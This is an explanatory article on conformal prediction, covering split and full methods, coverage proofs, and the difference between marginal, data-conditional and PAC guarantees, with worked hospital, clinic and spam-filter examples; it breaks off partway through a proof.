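# Inductive and Transductive Conformal Prediction: What a Coverage Guarantee for Future Observations Requires

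## What is conformal prediction, and what do "transductive" and "inductive" mean in it?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single predicted answer with a set of possible answers, constructed so that the true answer falls inside with a probability the user chooses in advance. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators at Royal Holloway, University of London developed it from the late 1990s onwards. It works with any predictive model, from a straight-line fit to a neural network, because its guarantee does not depend on how the model works or how good it is.

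Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a newly admitted patient will stay 6 days. To plan beds, the hospital also wants a range that contains the true length of stay 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds this range from the model's errors on other patients, whose length of stay the hospital already knows.

The range is an example of a *prediction set*, the set of answers that a method outputs for a new case. It is a list of labels in a classification problem and usually an interval when the answer is a number. A prediction set *covers* a case if it contains the true answer. α is the miss rate that the user will tolerate, so α = 0.1 corresponds to 90% coverage. Whether the set includes a candidate answer depends on the answer's *score*, a number that measures how badly it fits the model's prediction. The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the answer and the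 prediction. The *calibration set* consists of labelled cases (cases with known answers) that were not used to train the model, and its scores determine how large the prediction sets must be.

The method needs one assumption about the data, that the labelled cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning their joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the example of two draws, each 0 or 1, where (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each and (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the draws leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because if one draw is 0, the other is 1 with probability 3/4 rather than 1/2. Patient records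 drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive are also exchangeable but not independent.

### Split conformal prediction

The version that most practitioners use trains the model once. Its steps are:

1. Set aside n of the labelled cases as the calibration set and train the model on the rest. Write f(x) for the model's prediction at input x.
2. Compute the score of every calibration case, here the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
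3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the *threshold* q. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If that number exceeds n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new input x, output every answer whose score is at most q. With the absolute error, this is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose a model's absolute errors for nine calibration patients, in days, were 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.6. With α = 0.1, the threshold q is the ⌈0.9 × 10⌉-th smallest error, which is the ninth, so q = 3.6. A patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets the interval from 2.4 to 9.6 days, and every later patient gets the same margin of 3.6 days on either side.

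Guaranteeing 90% coverage with nine calibration patients requires using the largest error as the threshold. A threshold of 2.7 covers eight of the nine (89%), but it would cover a new patient only 80% of the time on average. The n+1 in the formula accounts for the new patient, as the proof below shows. Nine cases are also too few to support a guarantee stricter than 90%. At α = 0.05 the formula requires the tenth smallest of nine errors, so the threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

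The same procedure works with other scores, which produce sets of other shapes. For image classifiers, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label, so the prediction set lists every label with a high enough estimated probability. For numerical answers, dividing the absolute error by an estimate of how large the error is likely to be at that input gives narrower intervals for easy cases and wider ones for hard cases. *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) tested this on data from a simulator of bank queues, predicting the share of customers who leave because the queues are full. That share ranged from 0 to 0.7. Scaling the error reduced the median width of the 95% intervals from 0.39 to 0.28.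 The coverage guarantee holds for any score, but the choice of score greatly affects how useful the sets are.

### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses each labelled case either to train the model or to calibrate it. Full conformal prediction uses all n labelled cases for both. (For the full method, n counts all the labelled cases.) The obvious shortcut would be to train on everything and take the threshold from the errors on those same training cases, but a model usually fits its own training cases better than it fits a new one, so the threshold would come out too small. The way round this is to put the new case into the training data as well. Its answer is unknown, so the method tries every candidate in turn:

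1. Pick a candidate answer y for the new input x, and add (x, y) to the n labelled cases as if it were true.
2. Refit the model on all n+1 cases.
3. Compute the scores of all n+1 cases under the refitted model.
4. Keep y in the prediction set if its score is no larger than the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of the n+1 scores.
5. Repeat for every other candidate, and do the whole thing again for the next new case.

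For example, suppose four past patients stayed 1, 2, 3 and 4 days, the model predicts the average of the data, and α = 0.2. The rank in step 4 is ⌈0.8 × 5⌉ = 4, so a candidate drops out only if its score is strictly the largest of the five. With a candidate of 6 days, the average of the five numbers is 3.2. The candidate is 2.8 away from that average and the others are at most 2.2 away, so 6 drops out. With a candidate of 5 days, the average is 3. The candidate and the patient who stayed 1 day are both 2 away from it, so 5 stays in. Testing every candidate this way gives the interval from 0 to 5 days. Each candidate shifts the average towards itself, so the model must be refitted for each one.

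For its guarantee to hold, the usual conformal method needs a fitting algorithm that ignores the order of its data. An algorithm that gives extra weight to the most recent cases would treat the new case, which always comes last, differently from the rest, so its score would not be comparable with theirs. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, point out that this requirement is essentially a computational convenience, because an order-dependent algorithm can still give a valid prediction set if the new case's score is compared across all (n+1)! orderings of the data. With nine labelled cases, that means 3,628,800 orderings for each candidate, compared with ten scores from a single fit when the algorithm ignores order.

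Even with such an algorithm, the procedure takes a lot of computation. Gammerman and Vovk (2007), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, count one optimisation problem for every combination of new case and candidate label. Their standard data set of handwritten digits has 2,007 test images and ten possible labels, so it requires 20,070 fits, where split conformal prediction needs one. For numerical answers the number of candidates is infinite, and *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) notes that the procedure then cannot in general finish in finite time. One exception is ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Each error is a simple function of the candidate y, so a program can find the whole prediction set without trying candidates one by one.

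Full conformal prediction takes more computation than the split method but uses the data better. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared their split method with earlier full conformal methods on the Boston housing data, which records the prices of 506 homes in thousands of dollars. The split intervals had a median width of 9.5 at the 90% level, against 7.5 for the better of the two full methods, and 11.8 against 9.3 at the 95% level. At 99%, the split intervals were narrower, at 15.6 against 18.8. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the difference small. Intervals about a quarter wider at the 90% and 95% levels are not negligible on a data set of this size, but they are a modest drawback for a method that fits the model only once.

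Split conformal prediction is a special case of the full method. If we train a model on separate data and then run full conformal prediction on the calibration set, with a score that depends only on that model and the case being scored, the refit in step 2 changes nothing. The n calibration scores and the threshold are then the same for every candidate and every new case, which gives the four-step split procedure. The score also meets the order requirement, because it uses no calibration data other than the case being scored. The earlier training can still depend on the order of its data, which is convenient for neural networks.

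### Why the guarantee holds

Split conformal prediction is a special case of full conformal prediction, so one proof works for both. The proof needs only the fit in which the new case has its true answer, because coverage depends only on whether the prediction set includes that answer. The n+1 cases are exchangeable, and the same rule scores each of them regardless of their order, so the n+1 scores are exchangeable too.

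Suppose first that no two scores are equal. Then the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the sorted list. Write k for ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉. The true answer is in the prediction set exactly when the new score is among the k smallest, so

probability of coverage = k/(n+1).

Rounding up adds less than one to (1−α)(n+1). Dividing by n+1 therefore gives

1−α ≤ probability of coverage < 1−α + 1/(n+1).

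One detail needs checking for the split version, which takes its threshold from the n calibration scores alone and leaves the new score out. If the new score is among the k smallest of all n+1, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it and the true answer gets in. If the new score has a higher rank than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and the true answer stays out. Both ways of computing the threshold give the same result. (When k = n+1 the threshold is infinite and every answer gets in.)

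In the hospital example, the nine errors divide the range of possible errors into ten slots, and the tenth patient's error is equally likely to land in any of them. The prediction misses only if the error lands in the slot above 3.6, so the coverage is exactly 9/10. With a threshold of 2.7, an error in either of the top two slots would be a miss, which gives the 80%. For the 500 calibration images that Angelopoulos and Bates suggest, k is 451 and the coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

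Ties between scores can only raise coverage. The prediction set includes any answer whose score equals the threshold, so the lower bound on coverage still holds, but the upper bound can fail. For example, if every answer has the same score, the prediction set always contains every answer and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a corrected upper bound, which adds the probability that the new score ties with one of the others.

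The proof does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the data distribution. A bad model makes large errors, which raise the threshold and widen the intervals enough to compensate. Gammerman and Vovk illustrate this with simulated data from a linear model with five randomly drawn weights. They compared conformal intervals with Bayesian intervals, which rely on an assumed distribution for the weights. When that assumption was right, both kinds of interval were about equally narrow. When they set the assumed size of the weights to 1% of the truth, the Bayesian intervals stayed narrow, but those meant to contain 90% of the true answers contained only about 15%. The conformal intervals became much wider and kept their coverage.

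The lower bound also held on real data. Papadopoulos and colleagues split the Boston data at random 100 times, with 99 calibration cases and 25 test cases each time. Their 90% intervals with the absolute-error score covered between 93.6% and 97.7% of the test prices, depending on the variant of ridge regression. By the rank argument, average coverage should be 90/100 if there are no ties. The excess is larger than random splitting should produce, and the paper does not explain it.

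The guarantee is called *marginal coverage* because the probability averages over the random draws of both the labelled data and the new case.

### Where the two names come from

Vladimir Vapnik, co-inventor of the support vector machine, argued that someone who needs answers for particular cases should not first solve the harder problem of finding a general rule. He called answering those cases directly *transduction* and finding a general rule first *induction*. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025), an article on learning theory, credits him with the first explicit statement of the transductive approach.

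The earliest form of conformal prediction grew out of this idea. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, started from the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on a few of the training cases, the support vectors. To classify a new image as a 2 or a 7, they fitted the machine twice, once with each label. Suppose that only 5% of all the cases are support vectors in the fit with the label 7, and the new image is one of them. If 7 were the true label, the new image would be no more likely than any other case to be a support vector, so it would have had only a 5% chance of being one. That counts as evidence for 2, with a confidence of 95%. This is an early version of the rank argument, with a score that records only whether a case is a support vector.

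The experiment was small, with 800 training images and 100 test images, and the results were mixed. The new transductive classifier made five errors and left one image undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made one error. Gammerman and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used the double fit only to give each one a confidence, which was around 90%. Later work by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders replaced the yes-or-no test with graded scores and introduced the p-value form of the method, which keeps a candidate if more than a fraction α of the n+1 scores are at least as large as its own. This form is the full conformal procedure in different notation.

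Transduction required more computation in this line of work, not less as Vapnik had hoped, because every new case meant starting again. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues took what they called the "radical step" of going back to induction. Their method derives a rule once from part of the data, calibrates it on the rest, and applies it to every new case. They named it the inductive confidence machine, and the older method became known as the transductive confidence machine. Statisticians now mostly call the inductive method "split" conformal prediction and the transductive method "full" conformal prediction.

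### Three uses of "transductive"

The older names survive, and the literature uses "transductive" in three senses that do not always go together.

In the conformal literature, "transductive" most often describes the algorithm that refits the model for every new case. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024), for example, defines transductive conformal prediction by this refitting and inductive conformal prediction by the split into training and calibration data.

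"Transductive" can also describe the aim of the inference or the kind of guarantee that comes with it. Gammerman and colleagues call their problem transductive because they want the label of one particular example, not a general rule. Gammerman and Vovk observe that this distinction matters little for predictions without a guarantee, since any method that can label any new example implicitly defines a rule, and the only practical difference is whether anyone extracts and stores it. They find a deeper difference for predictions with a guarantee. Results about induction typically have two parameters, written here as α, the limit on the rule's error rate, and δ, the allowed probability that the calibration data produce a rule that exceeds that limit. Results about transduction have only α, the probability of an error on the example being predicted.

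*Fundamental bounds on efficiency-confidence trade-off for transductive conformal prediction* (2025) uses "transductive" in the remaining sense, for prediction sets that handle several test cases together. This is close to Vapnik's original setting, in which the unlabelled cases form a given collection, and Gammerman and colleagues had already sketched how to extend their method to several new examples at once. Usage also varies in learning theory. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching* uses a transductive model that makes only one prediction, and notes that transduction in general is broader.

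Split conformal prediction is inductive as an algorithm, because it trains one model, computes one threshold and stores both for reuse. But the guarantee that textbooks and software usually attach to it, marginal coverage, is transductive, because it has only the parameter α and concerns one new case. Papadopoulos and colleagues already combined the two in the original paper. They prove that the probability of a miss is at most α when the calibration set and the new example are both random, and then recommend the method for large data sets because the rule needs computing only once. In the hospital example, the 90% is an average over many imagined repetitions, each with nine fresh calibration patients and one new patient. The planner who computes the margin of 3.6 days once and applies it to every admission for the next year has a single draw of nine patients, and for that draw the long-run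 share of covered stays may be above or below 90%.

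## What does the usual guarantee say when one calibration set serves many predictions?

The hospital planner who adds 3.6 days on either side of every prediction needs to know how often that particular margin works. The answer is its *data-conditional coverage*, the probability that a new patient's interval contains the true length of stay, given the nine calibration patients that the hospital actually drew. Marginal coverage averages this probability over every set of nine patients that the hospital might have drawn instead. If D stands for the labelled data and C(D) for the data-conditional coverage, then

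marginal coverage = E[C(D)],

where E denotes the average over draws of D. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) defines the usual guarantee in this way, as a lower limit of 1−α on the expected value of C(D).

C(D) is random until the hospital draws its calibration patients, and fixed afterwards. If patients are independent draws from one distribution, the share of stays that fall inside their intervals approaches C(D) as admissions accumulate. C(D) is the share of all patients whose error is at most 3.6 days, which the planner can estimate only roughly from nine errors.

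### Each later case, taken singly

The marginal guarantee applies to every future case that is exchangeable with the calibration cases, although people often summarise it as a statement about the next case only. The rank argument compares one new score with the n calibration scores, so it holds for the 500th such patient after calibration as well as for the first. Taken singly, each patient's outcome has a probability of at least 1−α of falling inside its interval, with no recalibration between predictions. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, accordingly treats a whole test set by applying the one-case procedure to each of its members.

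The expected number of misses among m future patients is the sum of their individual miss probabilities. Each probability is at most α, so the expected number is at most αm, whether or not the misses are independent. For 1,000 admissions at α = 0.1, the expected number of misses is at most 100, or 10% of admissions.

This expected share is still an average over calibration sets. If the hospital recalibrated on fresh patients for every admission, an unlucky margin would affect only one patient, and the share of misses would settle at 10% over a long period. With a single calibration set, the expected share is still 10%, but the same margin applies to every patient, so the share of misses settles at 1−C(D), which could be 4% or 25%. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022), which uses conformal sets to guide a search for good experiments, notes that the average appears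 only across many independent, parallel experiments and that coverage within any one of them can differ substantially from it.

### How little an average rules out

Without further information about the method, the marginal guarantee puts only a weak limit on bad luck. Markov's inequality gives that limit. The miss rate 1−C(D) is never negative and its average is at most α. If it were t or more in a proportion p of all draws, those draws alone would contribute at least p × t to the average, so p × t cannot exceed α:

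probability that the data-conditional miss rate is at least t ≤ α/t.

With α = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the limit is 20%. A method with a 10% marginal miss rate could therefore leave one user in five with a predictor that is wrong at least half the time. A method reaches this limit if it misses half of all cases after one calibration draw in five and none after the other four, because its average miss rate is then 10%.

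A more extreme method covers every future case with probability 1 − α and none with probability α. For α = 0.1, it rolls a ten-sided die once, at calibration. If the die shows a 1, the method outputs the empty set for every future case, and otherwise it outputs the set of all possible answers. Each future case, on its own, has a 90% chance of being covered, so the marginal guarantee holds exactly. Yet one user in ten gets a predictor that is always wrong, and the other nine get one that is always right but uninformative.

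Split conformal prediction cannot behave like the die, because its threshold comes from observed errors. For the same reason, we can calculate exactly how its data-conditional coverage varies.

### The Beta law

Suppose the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so ties do not occur, and the threshold q is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores. Let F(s) be the share of all cases whose score is at most s.

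1. A new case is covered when its score is at most q, so the data-conditional coverage is C(D) = F(q).
2. Replace every calibration score S by F(S), its position in the whole population on a scale from 0 to 1. A case drawn at random is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, so the n positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The replacement keeps the scores in order, so C(D) is the k-th smallest of n uniform draws.
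3. The k-th smallest draw is at most t exactly when at least k of the n draws are at most t. Each draw is at most t with probability t, which gives

   probability that C(D) ≤ t = Σ (n choose j) t^j (1−t)^(n−j), summed over j from k to n.

4. Differentiating with respect to t leaves the density n!/((k−1)!(n−k)!) × t^(k−1) (1−t)^(n−k). This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k, written Beta(k, n+1−k).

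The mean of this distribution is k/(n+1), the marginal coverage that the rank argument gives. Its variance is k(n+1−k)/((n+1)²(n+2)), so the standard deviation is close to √(α(1−α)/n) for large n. The formula does not depend on the model or the shape of the error distribution, so a poor model and an excellent one calibrated on the same number of cases have the same distribution of coverage.

The result is older than conformal prediction. Vovk traces it to the classical theory of tolerance regions, ranges that should contain a given share of a population, which Samuel Wilks and John Tukey developed in the 1940s. Some tolerance regions control the expected share of the population inside the region, as marginal coverage does, while others control the probability that the share is large enough, which corresponds to what machine learning calls a PAC guarantee.

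In the hospital example k and n are both 9, and the sum in step 3 has a single term, t⁹. The data-conditional coverage is at most t only if all nine calibration patients come from the fraction t of patients with the smallest errors. It therefore falls below 80% with probability 0.8⁹, about 13%, and below 90% with probability 0.9⁹, about 39%. It exceeds 95% with probability about 37%. If 1,000 hospitals each calibrated on nine of their own patients, about 134 would have intervals that miss more than one stay in five, although coverage averaged over all 1,000 would still be about 90%. The probability of coverage below 50% is 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, compared with the upper bound of 20% from Markov's inequality.

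More calibration data reduces the risk of low coverage, though slowly. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, work through a case with 30 calibration points and a 90% target, where the threshold is the 28th smallest score and coverage follows a Beta(28, 3) distribution. Coverage falls below 85% with probability about 0.15 and below 80% with probability about 0.04. They call these "bad-calibration probabilities" and point out that they cannot be determined from mean coverage alone.

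The table gives the same quantities for a 90% target and five calibration sizes, computed from the Beta law.

| Calibration cases n | Rank k of the threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 | 35% | 20% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 | 43% | 11% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.05% | 2.1 | 47% | 1.5% |
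| 1,000 | 901 | 90.01% | 0.95 | 48% | under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 90.001% | 0.30 | 50% | under 0.001% |

Mean coverage is almost the same with 10 calibration cases as with 10,000, which is why the marginal guarantee can hold for a calibration set of any size. The standard deviation of coverage shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

As the calibration set grows, the chance that coverage falls below 90% rises towards one half. With ten cases, the distribution of coverage is lopsided: most calibration sets give coverage above 90%, and a minority fall far short. With 10,000 cases, it is almost symmetrical around 90%, so about half of all calibration sets fall short, nearly all of them by less than one percentage point. A larger calibration set makes shortfalls smaller, but making them rare requires a stricter threshold than the usual one, as in a PAC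 guarantee.

The derivation assumes that scores never tie and that draws are independent. If scores can tie, coverage is at least as good as the Beta law predicts. Independence is needed because step 3 multiplies probabilities, whereas the rank argument needs only exchangeable draws. Ramos and colleagues describe a result by Marques that relaxes the independence condition. If the calibration and future scores together form an exchangeable sequence that can go on indefinitely, the long-run share of covered cases follows the same Beta law.

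### Calibrating once in a clinic

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested what this means for a clinic. They start from a realistic hospital setting, in which experts label the data and the developers apply the split method once. The calibration set may be small because expert labels are expensive. The clinic then uses the calibrated model on new patients and rarely or never recalibrates it.

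Conformal prediction often attracts medical users because its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. Kladny and colleagues object that this is misleading when a clinic uses one calibration set for many patients. They note that observing 90% coverage as a frequency would require averaging over many independent calibration sets as well as many patients, and the clinic has only one calibration set.

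Their experiment uses a public collection of microscope images of stained colon tissue. Each image is a small patch that shows one of nine tissue types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer, and the task is to name the type. They trained a classifier on 10,000 patches and divided the rest into two parts. They split one part into many separate calibration sets of 10 to 200 patches, each representing one clinic that calibrates once. For each set, they computed a threshold for 90% coverage, then measured on the other part how often the resulting prediction sets contained the correct tissue type.

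Kladny and colleagues report results for calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 patches. At each size, coverage averaged over the calibration sets was above 90%, as the marginal guarantee requires. Coverage varied widely among the individual small sets, and with 10 patches, 19% of them gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only at 200 patches.

The Beta law predicts these results closely. With n = 10 the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, so the chance of coverage below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, about 20%. With 200 patches the chance is 1.5%, which would hardly show in a histogram. For calibration sets of 10 that fall below 85%, the law gives an average coverage of 77%, a miss rate of nearly one in four when the clinic was counting on one in ten.

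The close match means that the spread seen on these real images follows from the mathematics, not from a fault in the method. A clinician who reads only the marginal guarantee would have no reason to expect it. The random splitting also makes the experiment a favourable test, because all the patches come from the same collection and the only source of variation is the random calibration draw. A clinic would have that variation too, and its patients or microscopes might also differ from those in the calibration data.

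Kladny and colleagues somewhat overstate two points. The marginal guarantee holds for any single patient without recalibration, although they write that it presumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use. Fresh sets are necessary only if the long-run coverage frequency for one clinic is to match the average. They also consider guarantees conditional on the calibration set practically meaningful only when that set is very large. By the Beta law, however, 200 patches are enough to keep coverage above 85% in 98.5% of draws. Whether that is useful depends on how harmful a drop from 90% to 85% would be, and 200 expert labels is a lot for a rare disease but not for a common one.

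Their main recommendation, that a developer who quotes the guarantee should also report the size of the calibration set, follows from the evidence. Calibration sets of 10 and 200 give the same marginal guarantee but carry very different risks for the clinic that uses them.

### The spread in a spam filter

Vovk's 2012 paper contains an earlier example with a larger calibration set and a stricter target. The data are 4,601 emails, each labelled as spam or legitimate. Vovk shuffled them, used 2,602 to train a classifier made of many small decision trees, 999 to calibrate it and 1,000 to test it, and set α to 5%. He repeated the procedure with eight different random seeds, which changed both the shuffle and the random choices in training.

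The eight error rates on the test emails were 4.1%, 6.9%, 4.6%, 5.4%, 5.3%, 6.1%, 7.7% and 5.9%, averaging 5.75%. An error here is a prediction set that does not contain the email's true class.

Part of this spread is test noise. A predictor with a long-run error rate of exactly 5% would usually not make exactly 50 errors on 1,000 test emails, and this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The calibration draw adds about the same amount, because coverage with 999 calibration emails follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution. Together they give a predicted standard deviation of just under 1 point, close to the roughly 1.2 points among the eight observed rates. Only around half of the predicted variance reflects real differences between the predictors.

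The average and worst error rates are both somewhat high. The average of 5.75% would be about two standard errors above the 5% target if the eight runs were independent, but Vovk notes that they are not fully independent because they all reuse the same emails. He adds that other seeds usually gave fewer errors, and concludes that the error rates given the training data do not stray grossly from the target. Eight runs cannot support a firmer conclusion, but they show that a user with about 1,000 calibration cases can expect an error rate near 5%, though rarely exactly 5%.

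The marginal guarantee averages over new cases as well as over labelled data, so errors can be concentrated in one kind of case. In the same experiment, the error rate over the eight runs was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. A larger calibration set would not remove this difference. Vovk removed it by calibrating each class separately, with its own threshold, which gave average error rates of 5.10% and 5.15%.

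### Is the marginal guarantee worth having?

In early 2024 Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised conformal prediction in a series of blog posts. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use expressions of uncertainty, summarised his arguments and replied to them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024).

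Much of Recht's criticism concerns the two averages. Someone acting on a prediction for a particular patient wants *input-conditional coverage*, the probability of coverage for cases with that patient's characteristics. No method can usefully guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data. Recht adds that the calibration set has to be very large before a user can be highly confident that the intervals in hand have a high probability of being right. He also thinks the usual wording makes it easy to confuse the probability that the algorithm is correct with the probability that one of its predictions is correct. The 90% describes the procedure, not the probability that a patient whose interval runs from 2.4 to 9.6 days will stay that long.

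Another complaint is that researchers value the guarantee whether or not the intervals are useful. Recht points out that two data points are enough to produce sets with 95% coverage. With the standard split procedure, the threshold would be infinite, as it is for the nine patients at the 95% level, so the guarantee would hold but the user would learn nothing.

Recht also doubts that prediction sets matter much when people can correct their mistakes. He argues that if a doctor can change a treatment that is not working, acting on the single best prediction and then adjusting is nearly optimal.

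In *On conformal prediction*, the statistician John Cherian responded to the point about the calibration data with a calculation that compares two thresholds. His example is an admissions officer who wants a range for each applicant's final grades. The naive threshold is the plain (1−α) quantile of the held-out errors, which for 100 errors and a 90% target is the 90th smallest. The conformal threshold is the 91st smallest.

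Let r = αn, and suppose that r is a whole number. The naive threshold is the (n−r)-th smallest error, so its coverage follows Beta(n−r, r+1), with a mean of 1−α − (1−α)/(n+1). The conformal threshold is the (n−r+1)-th smallest, so its coverage follows Beta(n−r+1, r), with a mean of 1−α + α/(n+1). (Cherian writes k for αn, and the post prints the second law as Beta(n−k−1, k). That is a misprint for Beta(n−k+1, k), the only version that agrees with the mean the post goes on to give.)

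The conformal correction thus raises average coverage by exactly 1/(n+1), while the coverage of either threshold varies between calibration sets by an amount of order 1/√n. For n = 100 and α = 0.1, the correction raises average coverage from 89.1% to 90.1%, while the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points. Cherian's simulation, which uses 10,000 random calibration sets of 100 scores, also shows at 20 target levels that coverage varies between calibration sets by much more than the correction shifts the average. As n grows, the correction becomes negligible, and the coverage of both thresholds approaches the same normal distribution around the target.

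Cherian therefore describes conformal prediction as a way to remove the bias from an estimated quantile. He thinks its real contribution is the choice of score and the decision to measure errors on data the model has not seen. He thus concedes a good deal to Recht about what the finite-sample guarantee adds. He does not consider a method very practical if it is exact on average but has large deviations for individual data sets.

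How much the conformal correction matters depends on n and α. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is roughly 0.3√n times the correction. With 10,000 calibration cases the ratio is 30, so the correction is minor, but with ten cases the two are about equal. The correction also matters more at stricter targets, as Cherian says. For 99% coverage with 100 held-out errors, the naive threshold misses 1.98% of new cases on average, almost twice the intended rate, while the conformal threshold misses 0.99%. That difference is important in a safety application with few labelled failures.

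Cherian's calculation also shows that other methods share this variation, contrary to a stronger reading of Recht's criticism that treats it as a defect peculiar to conformal prediction. When the scores have a density, no method that estimates a quantile from n errors can have coverage that converges to the target faster than 1/√n. Someone who distrusts a conformal threshold from 50 cases would have equal reason to distrust any other distribution-free threshold from the same cases. The remedies are more data, a deliberately cautious threshold or assumptions about the distribution.

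Hullman accepts most of Recht's list of limitations but disputes the conclusions he draws from it. She points out that confidence intervals also come with a guarantee about the method, when users would prefer one about their particular interval. She thinks the value of any expression of uncertainty depends on the decision at hand and on what the user would otherwise have. Her example is a doctor using a neural network to help diagnose skin conditions. A list of the network's top few guesses always has the same length, but a conformal set grows when the network is unsure, and a longer list might prompt a hurried doctor to consider a condition they would have overlooked. She adds that Recht seems to leave out methods that calibrate separately for different classes or come closer to input-conditional coverage.

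In a comment on Hullman's post, a researcher on a pre-registered randomised trial reported that people labelled cases more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. This supports Hullman's point about sets that vary in length, but it is not evidence for the guarantee itself, because both groups had the same one. Hullman remains unsure how much prediction sets improve on simpler lists of likely labels, and expects this to depend on how well coverage holds when the data change.

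A marginal guarantee of 90% coverage does not mean that a classifier's single-label prediction sets are right at least 90% of the time, though readers will naturally assume it does. Suppose that 60% of cases get a single label, which is right 85% of the time, and that the sets for the other 40% contain the true label 97.5% of the time. The overall coverage is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 97.5% = 90%, as intended, but the cases that look most certain have a 15% error rate.

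Hullman later collected misreadings of this kind from medical papers in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024). One is that conformal prediction measures the uncertainty of an individual patient. She cites a *Nature Medicine* commentary that starts from the uniqueness of every patient and proposes conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The width of an interval can depend on the patient, but the 90% is still an average over patients. Other papers treat the score as a detector of unusual patients, or describe extensions of the method as if they could handle changes in the patient population without any assumptions about the change.

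Sceptics are responsible for the last misreading on Hullman's list when they write as if conformal methods could offer only marginal coverage. Kladny and colleagues avoid this mistake, since they exempt from their criticism several related methods that control the error rate for the given calibration set. The plain split method also has a guarantee beyond the marginal one. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, gives new proofs that its coverage is close to the target with high probability over the calibration data.

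## What guarantee covers the long-run error rate of one fixed predictor?

Someone who calibrates once needs a limit on the miss rate of the predictor that comes out. The *PAC guarantee* supplies one. The name is short for "probably approximately correct" and comes from the theory of machine learning. With C(D) for the data-conditional coverage, the guarantee is

P( C(D) ≥ 1−α ) ≥ 1−δ.

C(D) is a probability, so the formula puts one probability inside another. The inner probability is over new cases with the labelled data D held fixed, and the outer probability is over draws of D. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the calibration sets that a hospital might draw give a margin that covers at least 90% of all future stays.

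Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) proved that split conformal prediction has training-conditional coverage. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that no comparable finite-sample result was known for any other distribution-free method.

### One draw, any number of predictions

If later patients are independent draws from the same population as the calibration patients, the share of missed stays converges to 1−C(D). Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, adds that the number of misses among m later cases follows a binomial distribution, given the calibration set. The PAC guarantee bounds the rate 1−C(D) and does not depend on m, so it is the same for any number of predictions.

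The hospital takes the 5% risk δ only once, when it calibrates, so the risk does not add up over 1,000 predictions and needs no multiple-testing correction. After calibration the margin is fixed, and the margin's long-run error rate either meets the target or exceeds it, however many patients are admitted.

The share of misses in a finite batch varies by chance. If the miss rate is exactly 10%, the share among 1,000 admissions has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so a year with 11% misses would be unremarkable. The PAC guarantee covers the long-run miss rate, so a guarantee for one particular batch must also allow for this variation.

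### The proof for split conformal prediction

The proof uses the fact that the threshold is too low exactly when the calibration set contains too few of the badly predicted cases. Assume first that scores never tie, and let r be the score exceeded by the worst-predicted share α of the population. The value of r is unknown, but the proof only requires that it exists.

1. A threshold q has a miss rate above α exactly when q is below r.
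2. The procedure uses the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores as q. This score is below r exactly when at least k calibration scores are below r, which means that at most n−k of them are above it.
3. Each calibration score is above r with probability α, independently of the others. The number above r, called B here, therefore follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability α.
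4. Hence

   probability that the miss rate exceeds α = P(B ≤ n−k) = Σ (n choose j) α^j (1−α)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to n−k.

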